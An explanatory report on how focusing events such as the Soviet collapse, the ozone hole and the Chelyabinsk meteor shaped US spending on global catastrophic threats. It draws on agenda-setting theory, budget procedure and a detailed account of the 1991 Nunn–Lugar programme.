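# Focusing events and national spending on global catastrophic threats

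## What a focusing event is and how a budget takes in a new threat

A global catastrophic threat is a danger that could do severe harm across much of the world, such as nuclear war, the loss of the ozone layer or a large asteroid impact. Experts often describe such a danger long before any government spends much on it. Chemists warned in 1974 that common refrigerants could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and astronomers knew for decades that asteroids sometimes hit the Earth. In several cases governments spent serious money only after a shock, such as the breakup of a nuclear-armed state, a hole in the ozone layer or a meteor explosion above a city. Political scientists call such a shock a focusing event.

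Why did governments that had heard the warnings for years pay only after a shock, and did the shock cause the payment? The order of events suggests that it did, but proves little, because the budget may already have been rising or may have risen for an unrelated reason. The answer matters to anyone who expects governments to take a danger seriously only after something has gone wrong, as many people do with artificial intelligence.

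### What counts as a focusing event

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, introduced the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He used it loosely to cover disasters, symbols that caught on, and policymakers' personal experiences. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) narrowed the term so that he could compare events. His definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes in full, has four parts. The event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals possible harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously", which leaves officials little chance to keep the problem among specialists.

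DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, applied this demanding test to the pandemic and concluded that COVID-19 fails it because experts had expected something similar, it built up over months, and it struck everywhere. It still had a profound effect on what Congress and the press discussed. So an event can change politics a great deal without being a focusing event in Birkland's sense.

Global threats also fit the definition poorly. The ozone hole deepened over several years, and only its announcement was sudden. The comet that hit Jupiter in 1994 harmed nobody and counts only because it revealed what a similar object could do on Earth. The condition about a definable place is of little use when the danger is to the whole planet, so it makes sense to drop it in such cases and define a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that does harm or reveals possible harm, and that officials and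 the public learn of at about the same time.

Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference draft, Birkland (2019) admits that his theory works only in hindsight, and in his own research he looked for effects in the two years after an event. The word "potential" also avoids a circular argument. If an event counted as focusing only when policy changed afterwards, the claim that focusing events change policy would be true by definition and explain nothing. In this report, an event counts as focusing because of its suddenness, its rarity and what it reveals. Whether any money followed is a separate question, which has to be answered from the budgets.

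### Three streams, and someone to join them

Kingdon built his theory from interviews with people who worked on American health care and transport policy. He wanted to explain why some subjects reach the government's agenda while others, no less serious, never do. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, summarizes Kingdon's answer as three streams that run separately through the political system. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem the government should fix. The policy stream consists of proposals that analysts and officials have worked out, some of them years earlier and for other purposes. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of leadership, pressure from interest groups and the public mood.

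A subject gets its chance during a short period when the streams meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. A crisis or an election can open one. For the streams to meet, somebody has to connect the problem of the day with an existing proposal and persuade politicians that now is the time to act. Kingdon called this person a policy entrepreneur, and the role can fall to a senator, a civil servant, a scientist or a lobbyist. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues stress in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* that the entrepreneur needs to have a solution ready before drawing attention to the problem, because the window will probably close before anyone could draft one.

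Washington's response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 followed this order. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks, and Birkland points out that the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. Congress created the commission to investigate how the attacks had happened more than a year later.

If an event works only by giving an existing proposal its chance, the event alone never explains the spending that follows. Kingdon said that a focusing event needs an accompaniment. This is usually latent concern, meaning worry that experts or officials already hold but that has not yet led to any spending. DeLeo and colleagues go further and cite research in which single events tended not to open policy windows. Instead, windows opened after experience with the same problem had accumulated. On that evidence, a shock that seems to have changed everything may have been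 the last in a series.

Critics have also noted that Kingdon's theory explains how a subject gets onto the agenda but not what happens next, and many subjects go no further. Several scholars whom Signé reviews therefore add a later stage, a "decision window", in which party numbers and vetoes decide whether the proposal becomes policy. Keeping a programme funded takes longer-lasting support, since in the United States most programmes of the kind discussed here depend on a new vote every year. A six-month window may therefore be long enough to pass a law but too short to sustain the programme.

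### Why ordinary years bring little money

A rare danger produces no recent victims. For example, a catastrophe that had a one in 100,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill a billion people would kill an average of 10,000 people a year. Yet an official who served for forty years would have a 99.96 percent chance of never seeing it in office, and nothing in the yearly statistics would change to alert anyone. Kingdon noted that an air crash gets far more attention than the larger number of people who die one or two at a time on the roads. A danger that has killed nobody lately lacks even those scattered deaths to draw attention to it.

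The benefits of prevention also spread across every country, whoever pays. Suppose a programme costs the United States $100 million a year and prevents an average of $1 billion a year in harm worldwide. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's people, so if the harm would fall equally per person, they get back about $40 million, less than they spend. If it would fall in proportion to economic output, of which the United States has about a quarter, they get back about $250 million, and the programme is worth funding even if no other country contributes. Free-riding therefore explains inaction by small countries better than inaction by the United States.

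Much of what it leaves unexplained has to do with whose budget covers the cost. A catastrophe would harm everyone, but the programme to prevent it belongs to one agency, where it competes with work the agency prefers. In 2005, Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90 percent of the near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020. Dreier (2019) reports in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that the search received less than $4 million a year for the next five years, which was about 0.02 percent of NASA's spending and less than the travel budget for its headquarters staff. Nobody had argued that asteroids were harmless, but the search had no strong supporters inside the agency.

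Attention to one danger can also reduce attention to another. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland (2009) describes how federal interest in limiting damage from floods and storms, already fading by mid-2001, faded further once terrorism took over the agenda. He adds that the September 11 attacks gave the government little new information about the risk of terrorism but changed how much people cared about it.

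### From request to spending

"The government put money into it" can mean several things in the United States, and the cases below differ in which of them happened.

The process starts with the budget request, the sum the president asks Congress to give an agency for a coming year. According to *The Executive Budget Process* (Fiorentino and Riccard, 2022), work begins about 18 months before the fiscal year, which starts on October 1. Agencies usually send their proposals to the White House budget office 13 months ahead, the office cuts or changes them, and the president is supposed to submit the full budget by the first Monday in February. Congress does not have to follow it. Because of this calendar, the request responds slowly to a shock. A shock in mid-February comes too late for the request just submitted, and the next one covers a year that starts about 20 months after the shock.

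Congress sets policy and provides money in separate laws. An authorization sets up a programme or requires an agency to do something, and it may name a sum. But it provides no money by itself, and Congress may later fund the programme at a lower level or not at all, even where the authorization specifies "not less than" a certain amount (Saturno 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*). Politicians can therefore pass an authorization in response to an event without committing any money. The asteroid mandate of 2005 was a law of this kind.

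The money comes from an appropriation, a law that lets the agency sign contracts and draw on the Treasury for stated purposes, usually within a stated time. Congress normally passes appropriations once a year, though it can pass a supplemental one in between. The amount can differ from the request. NASA asked for $20.8 million for its asteroid search for 2011 and, by Dreier's figures, got $7.8 million. Later in the decade Congress gave more than the White House had asked for. A new authorization may bring no money, and Congress can also appropriate money without one. House and Senate rules call for the authorization to come first, but the chambers can waive those rules, and the money can still legally be spent.

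A quicker route is transfer authority, which is permission to move money already voted for one purpose to another. Agencies have some freedom to shift funds within a single account, which officials call reprogramming, but Riccard and Fiorentino (2023) explain in *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* that moving funds between accounts is illegal unless a statute specifically allows it. Transfers are attractive after a shock because nobody has to find new money, but some other programme loses what the new one gains, and its managers may resist.

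Spending is the last step. The White House budget office releases an appropriation in portions, often quarterly, and the agency then has to commit the money and pay the bills. A president may hold funds back for a time or ask Congress to cancel them, and money that an agency fails to commit in time expires. The amount spent can therefore be much smaller than the amount announced in the weeks after an event. A programme with its own budget line, meaning a separately named entry in the budget, is more visible and easier to defend, whereas one inside a larger account can disappear with little notice.

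### Four shocks and two claims

A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 and the end of the Soviet Union that December raised the question of who would control Soviet nuclear weapons. Between the two events, Congress allowed the Defense Department to use up to $400 million that it had already approved for other purposes to help secure and destroy the weapons.

British scientists reported in May 1985 that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring, which became known as the ozone hole. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals responsible, and in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer countries do without them.

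Fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter in July 1994 and left dark scars that astronomers watched from Earth. Four years later, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*, Congress directed NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects a kilometre or more across within ten years.

A meteor exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk on February 15, 2013, injuring more than a thousand people. The event showed how poorly surveys cover objects that approach from the Sun's direction (*From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons*, 2026). In 2016, NASA opened an office to coordinate planetary defense (NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy*, 2025).

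There are two competing claims about these cases. One is that a focusing event leads governments to spend money they had refused to spend before and would otherwise have kept refusing to spend. If that is right, an appropriation or a transfer should follow soon after the event, it should fund something officials had proposed earlier without success, and no other motive should explain it equally well.

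The rival claim is that events produce only laws and studies, and that money usually comes when some powerful part of the government finds its own use for the programme. Dreier argues this about asteroids. He notes that the arguments for searching the sky were the same in 2010 as in 2005, and that the two big increases NASA requested, for 2011 and 2014, both coincided with plans to send astronauts to an asteroid. SpacePolicyOnline says the Chelyabinsk meteor "galvanized interest" in the threat. Both accounts may be correct, because an event can raise interest in a threat without raising funding to address it.

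The research on disasters does not settle which claim to expect either. DeLeo and colleagues report that many laws passed after disasters do little except put more money into existing programmes, nearly the opposite of what Dreier found at NASA. NASA's request for 2014, which doubled the money for the asteroid search to about $40 million, reached Congress after the meteor exploded on February 15. But Dreier notes that the White House had settled on the figure before the explosion, so the meteor cannot explain the increase.

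## How a sudden event changes what people will pay to prevent

A sudden event can raise what people will pay to prevent a danger by giving them new information about it, such as how often it strikes, how much damage it does or whether the defences against it work. It can also make a known danger vivid, so that people think and care about it more while learning little. Most events do some of both, but the two effects should change a budget differently. If a government has learned that a danger is greater than it thought, its spending should rise roughly in line with what it learned and stay up. If the event only made the danger vivid, spending may rise by far more or far less than the facts justify, and may fall again once people think about something else.

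### How far one impact should move an estimate

Suppose, for illustration, astronomers estimate that an asteroid of a certain size hits the Earth once in 200 years, and they give this estimate as much weight as if they had watched for 200 years and seen one impact. If one impact occurs in the next 100 years, they would have the equivalent of two impacts in 300 years, and the estimate would rise to one in 150 years. If none occurs, the estimate would fall to one in 300 years. This is Bayesian updating, in which new evidence shifts an estimate by an amount that depends on how much evidence already supported it.

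Suppose also that each impact would do $30 billion of damage. The average loss is $150 million a year if impacts happen once in 200 years, and $200 million if they happen once in 150. A government that spent in proportion to the average loss would raise its spending by a third. If the first estimate had rested on ten times as much evidence (ten impacts in 2,000 years), one more impact in the next century would move it only to about one in 191 years, which would hardly justify changing the budget.

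If the impact came next year, the astronomers would have two impacts in 201 years, and their estimate would rise at once to about one in 100. It would then take 199 years without an impact to return to one in 200. So where records are sparse, a sharp rise in concern after a single event can be reasonable, but a sharp fall a few years later is much harder to justify.

A comet strike on Jupiter barely changes the estimate of how often comets hit the Earth, because Jupiter is far larger, has much stronger gravity and is hit much more often. Pictures of the scars can still sway voters. On Birkland's account, the September 11 attacks also had their effect mainly by making a known danger vivid. The Chelyabinsk meteor, by contrast, added information that led scientists to raise their estimate of how often small objects strike the Earth.

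### What homeowners buy after a flood

Telling the two effects apart requires a case in which people already have good information about the danger, and American flood insurance comes close. Many communities have decades of flood records, and Army Corps of Engineers maps show owners where their property lies in relation to the flood plain. The federal government sets the premiums and does not raise them for a home that has flooded. Owners decide every year whether to buy. If they were already using the records, one more flood should change few owners' decisions.

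A flood leads more people to buy insurance, but the effect fades. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance policies across the United States from 1990 to 2007, when 643 large floods hit 92 percent of the counties in his sample. He compared each flooded community with itself in the year before the flood, controlling for other changes in its state at the time. The number of policies per person rose by 8 percent in the year of the flood and was 9 percent above its pre-flood level a year later. It then declined, and after nine years he could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The increase was also small compared with the number of owners who have no insurance. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties in the United States are uninsured.

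Owners in communities that had not flooded also bought more insurance if they shared a local television market with a flooded community. Their increase was about a third as large. Within a market, distance from the flood made no difference, even though the Minneapolis market stretches for more than 400 miles. Owners also did not react more strongly when the flooded county had a flood history like their own, as they should have if they were treating the news as evidence about their own risk. Purchases rose equally after costly and less costly floods, which suggests that owners were not learning about damage either. The affected places had news coverage in common. Stations in markets with a large flood ran more than three times as many stories about such floods as stations elsewhere.

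Gallagher then simulated owners who gave equal weight to every flood since 1958 and updated their beliefs by the rule in the asteroid example. The simulated owners generally reacted less to a new flood than real ones did, and their reaction took longer to fade. The simulation matched the real pattern better when he gave old floods less weight than recent ones.

Forgetting would explain this, but so would people moving house. In an average year, newcomers made up about 5.5 percent of a county's population. If they know only the floods they have lived through, a town's knowledge of past floods can fade even if no resident forgets them. Consistent with this, purchases fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones. But if newcomers were the ones reacting, purchases should also have jumped more after a flood in counties with many newcomers, and they did not. The distinction matters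 for governments because legislators and officials also leave, and their successors may never have lived through the event that started a programme.

People do not always discount the past in this way. In an earlier study, Davis found that residents' beliefs after officials disclosed new cancer cases nearby fitted the model in which people use the whole record. Gallagher (2014), in an article for the London School of Economics, points out that all those cases fell within three years, whereas floods are spread over decades. Asteroid impacts are spread over centuries or longer, so people have even less chance to combine them into a sensible estimate.

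Gallagher mentions an earlier proposal by economists to sell flood insurance policies that run for several years or renew automatically, so that people who buy soon after a flood stay insured once their alarm fades. He is cautious about the idea because most premiums were 30 to 40 percent above the expected damage, and some frightened buyers may have been buying too much. After a shock, a government can likewise choose between a one-year grant and a programme that continues unless somebody stops it.

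### What voters reward

Flood insurance pays for damage to the buyer's own home but does not prevent it. Preventing a danger to everyone takes public money, so the politicians who vote for the spending have to consider how it will affect their chances at the next election.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in each county with the county's vote in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and contingency planning. They added up each county's spending over the three years before an election and tested whether the president's party did better where spending had risen. They compared each county with itself over time, so that a county that always votes for one party could not distort the result, and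 they removed the national swing.

Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that US voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but they found no gain from preparedness spending. They estimated that raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, and that the party gained one vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage over a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The long-run estimate is imprecise, since the standard error allows for anything from about $3 to about $27, though even $3 would be a good return. Additional projects would also probably prevent less damage per dollar than the average one.

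Federal spending followed the same pattern as the votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices. When a county suffered more damage, it received more relief, but its preparedness funding did not measurably change.

A threat that has not yet harmed anyone is at a disadvantage in attracting public money. The comet that hit Jupiter harmed nobody on Earth, and hardly anyone could point to a loss from the ozone hole in 1985, so there was little or nothing to compensate. Any money that followed these events had to pay for prevention, which Healy and Malhotra found voters did not reward.

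Voters rewarded relief spending but not preparedness spending, apparently because relief often arrived as a payment to a particular person. Relief that went to whole communities, such as money for debris removal, earned no votes. Whether voters would reward preparedness money paid to individuals is unknown, because only 0.4 percent of it went to them. Voters did not simply look at the last year before the election, because spending over one year and over three years had similar effects. Nor were they crediting the wrong president for preparedness, since projects that began and ended within one term also earned no votes.

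Healy and Malhotra's results do not rule out a burst of spending on prevention after a very vivid event. After September 11 the government put large sums into stopping attacks on passenger jets, and Healy and Malhotra point out that travellers can see airport security, whereas people seldom notice a better levee. Hurricane Katrina even made levees popular for a time. In January 2005, experts described the danger of flooding in California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", and little happened. Katrina struck New Orleans that August, and in 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control with 64 percent of the vote. Los Angeles County, which would gain little directly from most of the work, voted 67 percent in favour. Californians had learned almost nothing new about their own levees from Katrina, so the vividness of the disaster seems to have led them to approve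 the spending.

Even in New Orleans, public concern about flood protection faded within three years of Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2 percent named hurricane protection as the top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, so the real drop was probably smaller, but the difference in wording is unlikely to explain all of it.

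The voting results concern presidents, but Congress appropriates the money. Healy and Malhotra tried the same analysis on Senate elections. Their estimates were imprecise, though the effect of preparedness again came out close to zero.

### Which disasters changed the agenda

Organized groups, rather than voters, do most of the work of turning an event into policy. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured how much the agenda on each subject grew after an event and related the growth to deaths, property damage and the number of people the event could affect. Birkland later acknowledged that this measured how much people talked about an event but not what they said.

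*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) examines how some groups try to widen the debate after an event while others try to contain it. Which of them succeed depends on the kind of event and on how the people who work on the problem are organized. Earthquakes and hurricanes both do visible damage, but seismologists and engineers had long pressed for earthquake research and safer buildings, and Congress had set up a national earthquake programme in 1977. Hurricanes had no comparable lobby for prevention, and debate after them tended to turn to relief.

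The contrast between oil spills and nuclear accidents is sharper. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had been deadlocked for fourteen years over a law on oil spill cleanup, but a bill was waiting and nobody could deny that the oil had done harm. The law passed in 1990. Television showed oiled wildlife in a place Americans thought of as untouched wilderness, and Birkland doubts that a spill in an industrial harbour would have caused the same outrage. He also wonders whether the spill would have had the same effect twenty years earlier, when such pictures would have been harder to broadcast.

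At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a nuclear reactor partly melted down in March 1979. The harm was hard to see or measure, and Americans were already bitterly divided over nuclear power, so the accident gave each side something to argue about and changed few positions. Its policy results were less concrete than those of the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The two accidents differed in visibility, in the state of the debate and in whether Congress had a bill close to passing, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. The success after Exxon Valdez was also a change in the rules for cleaning up oil, which is different from getting Congress to fund a new programme every year.

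In *Lessons of Disaster*, a book on aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes, Birkland lists the conditions under which attention becomes policy, which include media coverage, an issue that matters to much of the public, advocacy groups and ideas that already exist. An event can bring the coverage and the public interest, but it cannot produce experienced advocates or a worked-out proposal in a few weeks.

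### Attention fades and budgets jump

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem usually rises and falls, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first experts worry about the problem but the public does not. In the next stage, "alarmed discovery", which often follows a dramatic event, people are shocked but confident that the problem can be solved. They then realize how much money solving it would take, and that it would mean changing arrangements that suit many of them. Interest declines, and another problem takes its place. In the final stage the problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than it had before the discovery, and the agencies and programmes that began at the peak tend to survive.

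Downs thought the cycle was most likely when most people do not suffer from the problem in daily life. Global catastrophic threats fit that description well until a catastrophe happens. His last stage also gives some reason to think that a short burst of attention can have a lasting effect if someone uses it to create an institution.

In the account of Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two American political scientists, a small circle of specialists, officials and interested companies usually runs policy on a subject with little interference, and the policy stays much the same. Now and then, often because news coverage has turned critical, the subject reaches the president and the leaders of Congress. Many specialist circles can work at the same time, but national leaders can deal with only a few subjects at once, so when they take one up they may change the policy a great deal.

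The federal budget follows the same pattern. Jones, Baumgartner and their colleagues collected the yearly percentage changes in categories of federal spending since the Second World War. Most of the changes were close to zero, a few were enormous, and moderate ones were rarer than in a bell curve. Their explanation is that officials cannot attend to everything, so they start from last year's figure, ignore small signs of trouble and then make a large correction when they can no longer ignore the problem.

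The figures do not show that focusing events caused the few enormous changes in spending. A war, an election or a new president's plans can also produce a jump, as Dreier argues happened with NASA's asteroid search. Percentages exaggerate changes in small programmes. Doubling spending on that search took only about $20 million, which would be a very small change in a large agency's budget.

Jones and Baumgartner also compared stages of government and found that changes grew more uneven as acting became harder, from news coverage through congressional hearings to budgets. This largely explains why attention can rise without any money moving. A newspaper can take up a subject in a day, and a committee can hold a hearing within weeks, without taking money from another programme. An appropriation needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and usually the president, and when total spending is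 fixed, it takes money from a programme that already has defenders. A politician who wants to show concern can hold a hearing, order a study or vote for an authorization, and if Healy and Malhotra are right, voters would not reward them for also funding prevention.

Birkland observes that opponents of a change can try to slow the debate until alarm gives way to a discussion of costs. The budget process is slow enough that opponents of new spending may not need to do this.

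## The Soviet collapse and the Nunn–Lugar money of 1991

In November 1991, a plan to help the Soviet Union secure its nuclear weapons failed in Congress, but a narrower version became law 29 days later. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, sponsored the second version. Both versions responded to the same crisis, so the crisis alone cannot explain why only one passed.

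### The coup and the first proposal

In August 1991, hard-line Soviet leaders tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev while he was in the Crimea. They cut his communications and detained him, but the coup failed after three days. Nunn was at a conference in Budapest when a Russian friend telephoned and urged him to come to Moscow at once. According to *The Nunn-Lugar Vision*, a booklet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which is closely tied to Nunn, he visited Gorbachev in the Kremlin and asked, "Did you retain command and control of nuclear weapons during the coup?" Gorbachev did not reply, and Nunn inferred that he had not. The Soviet Union had about 30,000 nuclear warheads at the time.

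Nunn had worried about those weapons before he went to Moscow. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013), a review of the law's origins for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes two of the people involved, who wrote that both senators were concerned about "loose nukes" long before the Soviet Union broke up. In Kingdon's terms, the coup gave urgency to a latent concern.

A week after the coup, Les Aspin, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed giving the Soviet Union $1 billion in humanitarian aid. Nunn instead wanted to help convert Soviet arms factories to civilian work and build ties between American and Soviet forces. The two chairmen combined their ideas that autumn, while the House and Senate were reconciling their versions of the annual defence authorization bill. Their amendment would have used defence money for humanitarian aid and for moving, storing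 and dismantling nuclear and chemical weapons. It would also have paid to convert factories, clean up military sites, and house and retrain officers leaving the Soviet missile forces.

The United States was in a recession, and many members of Congress did not want to vote for aid to a former enemy while Americans were out of work. The White House did little to help. Nunn and Aspin withdrew their amendment on November 13. On November 22, the Los Angeles Times article *Funds Sought to Control Soviet 'Loose Nukes'* quoted an official who blamed the mood in Congress on the falling stock market and recent election results.

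### Twelve days in November

While that proposal was failing, Soviet visitors were asking Washington for help. Around October 24, Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister responsible for atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked the money and facilities to store and dismantle its weapons. By mid-November, one of Gorbachev's senior advisers and two Moscow defence analysts had made similar appeals.

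The physicist Ashton Carter and his colleagues at Harvard had just finished a six-month study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*. They argued that Soviet control of nuclear weapons was already weak and could break down if republics seceded or civil order collapsed. Warheads, bomb material or expertise might then reach other countries or armed groups. They recommended that the United States pay for a programme to prevent this. Carter told reporters that the Soviets could dismantle about 2,000 weapons a year without American help, so the 15,000 at issue would take more than seven years, which he thought far too long.

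On November 19, David Hamburg brought Carter together with Nunn and Lugar. Hamburg was president of the Carnegie Corporation, the New York foundation that had helped pay for the study. Carter described its findings, then stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft a bill. Two days later he repeated his briefing at a breakfast for about 16 senators from both parties, and the next day Nunn and Lugar called for action in a *Washington Post* article. The Senate adopted their amendment by 86 votes to 8 on November 25, twelve days after the first plan had failed. The House agreed by voice vote, and President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on December 12.

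The Soviet Union did not formally end until about two weeks later, so Congress was responding to the coup and the prospect of a breakup.

### What Congress allowed

The sums changed during the drafting. Nunn and Lugar later recalled that the senators at the breakfast wanted $500 million for destroying weapons and $200 million for humanitarian aid. The Los Angeles Times reported at the time that the new proposal would not pay for American military flights carrying food and medicine. The Senate voted for $500 million, and the final law allowed up to $400 million for destroying weapons and up to $100 million for transporting food, medical supplies and other humanitarian aid.

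Both parts let the president transfer existing money, so Congress added nothing to the defence budget. The sponsors had attached their plan to an unrelated bill about transferring tanks and artillery to NATO allies, which became the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*. The act let the president move money only "to the extent provided in an appropriations Act", and Congress gave that permission for the weapons money in its next law, an emergency spending act. Officials could take the $400 million from the Pentagon's 1992 operations and maintenance funds or from its working capital, but not from anything the defence secretary considered essential to military readiness, such as training.

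Congress required the weapons money to count against the 1992 limit on defence spending, so it could not reduce what was available under the limits for other purposes. But the money for transporting aid counted as an emergency requirement if the president agreed to designate it as one. For both, he had to tell Congress in advance which account the money would come from.

Congress also attached conditions that made the plan look less like a gift. Before any republic could receive help with its weapons, the president had to certify that it was committed to six things:

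- spending substantial sums of its own on destroying weapons;
- giving up military modernization beyond its legitimate defence needs;
- keeping material from old warheads out of new ones;
- helping the United States to verify the destruction;
- obeying arms control agreements;
- respecting human rights, including those of minorities.

The Nunn–Lugar law permitted the president to set up the programme but did not require him to. He could ask recipients to repay the cost in oil, minerals or other goods.

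### Why the second plan passed

Nunn and Lugar halved the first plan's total and dropped the factory conversion, the environmental cleanup and the housing for officers. The senators promoting the new version called it a "national security issue, not a foreign aid issue". The narrower purpose answered the objection that had defeated the first plan, because senators who had refused to approve aid to Russians during an American recession could vote to destroy missiles that had been aimed at the United States.

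Taking the money from the defence budget made the Nunn–Lugar plan easier to defend, since nobody had to raise taxes or cut a domestic programme. But the Nunn–Aspin plan would also have used defence money, so the source of the money cannot explain why only Nunn–Lugar passed. The administration's position changed little either. After the breakfast, a White House spokesman still said that the administration needed no more authority or aid for the Soviets that year.

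Lugar's support changed the politics. The Los Angeles Times described the first plan as a proposal from the Democratic leadership, and Republican senators had little reason to take a risk for it when their president was unenthusiastic. Having a senior Republican as co-sponsor gave them some protection against the charge of giving money to Moscow.

Carter's study added detail and outside authority to an argument that Nunn had been making since the summer. Nunn and Lugar wrote that once their colleagues heard it, the domestic hostility to Soviet aid seemed minor compared with the danger, and that they had never seen Senate opinion change so abruptly. Carter remembered the breakfast as partly a bargaining session. In a book with William Perry, a Stanford defence expert who also attended the November 19 meeting, he wrote that some senators gave their support for reasons other than the problem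 itself, and that Nunn had sworn him to secrecy about the deals.

All of these changes came within twelve days, so nobody can measure how much each contributed. I think the narrower purpose mattered most, because without it Lugar and Carter would have been asking senators to vote for the same aid package that had just failed. Nunn and Lugar later restored the items they had removed in November to win votes. In March 1992 they visited Russia and Ukraine with two other senators, and they then persuaded Congress to add factory conversion, cleanup and officers' housing to the programme for the next fiscal year.

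### What the Pentagon did with the money

Congress gave its permission within weeks, but the Pentagon took years to use it. *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, reported that a shortage of funds had not been a problem. By July 1992, officials had not assigned most of the $400 million to any project. That October, the *FY93 Department of Defense Appropriations Act* (1992) gave the Pentagon authority to transfer another $400 million in the 1993 fiscal year.

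By the end of 1992, according to GAO's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (1993), the Pentagon had legally committed $20.4 million, almost all of it for Russia and none for projects in Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan, the three other republics with Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. The largest item was $8.2 million for equipment to deal with nuclear accidents. By January 30, 1993, the Pentagon had proposed to commit a total of $303.5 million to 22 projects and some general support. By late January, it had delivered 250 armoured blankets, which protect weapons in transit, and six sets of emergency access equipment. In the year after the law passed, officials and scientists made 343 trips to the former Soviet Union that cost $1.7 million. GAO found that few, if any, nuclear weapons had been dismantled as a direct result of the money.

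Russia had ruled out the most obvious use of the Nunn–Lugar money, which was American help in dismantling its warheads. Kelley (1993) told the Senate in *Soviet Nuclear Weapons* that Russian officials neither needed nor wanted Americans to take part. That left supporting work, such as safer railcars, containers for bomb material and the design of a storage building.

Each recipient also had to sign agreements before most projects could begin. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994) reports that Ukraine took nearly a year to sign an agreement on dismantling missiles and bombers, which held up $135 million. The Russian parliament delayed a centre to employ weapons scientists for almost two years. American engineers tried to adapt surplus American railcars to carry Russian warheads, found that difficult, and then spent two years developing equipment to improve Russian railcars. The armoured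 blankets began to arrive soon after Russia had finished bringing its short-range nuclear weapons home from the other republics, too late to protect those shipments.

Transfer authority caused further delays. In 1991 it let Congress fund the program from existing defense accounts instead of appropriating new money. Pentagon officials then had to find the money in those accounts, and they had difficulty paying for $310 million of projects planned for 1993. The working fund they had used for earlier projects had nothing available for this purpose by then. The article *Dribbling aid to Russia* also attributes some of the delay to red tape.

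Officials had two years to transfer the 1992 money, and when the 1993 fiscal year ended on September 30 they lost the right to use $212 million of it, more than half of the original authority. They told GAO that slow agreements and changing projects were to blame. In November 1993 Congress agreed to continue both years' authority, according to the U.S. Code, but only as far as the appropriations acts allowed. The *Conference Report* on that year's defence appropriation extended the 1993 authority but did not mention the expired 1992 authority, which officials were still trying to recover in 1994.

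By June 1994, the Pentagon had committed $223 million in total and paid out about $50 million. Both sums had been growing since 1992, so they were almost certainly lower at the end of 1993. After two years, the programme had therefore committed less than 28 percent of the $800 million that Congress had allowed it to transfer and had spent at most about 6 percent. The transfer authority that lapsed was about four times what the Pentagon had paid out even by June 1994.

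Congress kept the figure of $400 million after the funding method changed. It appropriated that sum directly for the 1994 fiscal year, and the Pentagon planned to request it every year for the rest of the decade. Officials told GAO that they believed Congress found $400 million acceptable, though they had never estimated what the whole task would cost. The amount seems to have come from the bargaining of November 1991 and stayed because everyone was used to it. Congress provided between $300 million and $400 million in most years until 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*.

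### The charge that it was wasted

In a paper published after the war in Chechnya had begun, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, called on Congress to end the programme. It argued that an emergency measure had become a permanent Pentagon bureaucracy after the emergency had passed. Cato said the programme had done little to destroy weapons, and that projects such as converting factories and housing officers did little to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. It also argued that the aid might make Americans less safe, because it covered costs Russia's military would otherwise have had to pay and so freed money for modernization and the war.

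GAO's auditors agreed with some of this. Russia had dismantled missiles under arms control treaties for decades without American help, and GAO calculated that Russia could meet its START I obligations the same way. It said that the programme's officials had overstated Russia's need, and that the prospects for factory conversion were "unclear at best". Russia also already had equipment like the cranes and cutting tools that the Pentagon intended to send. Where Russia would have paid for something anyway, American aid freed Russian money for other uses.

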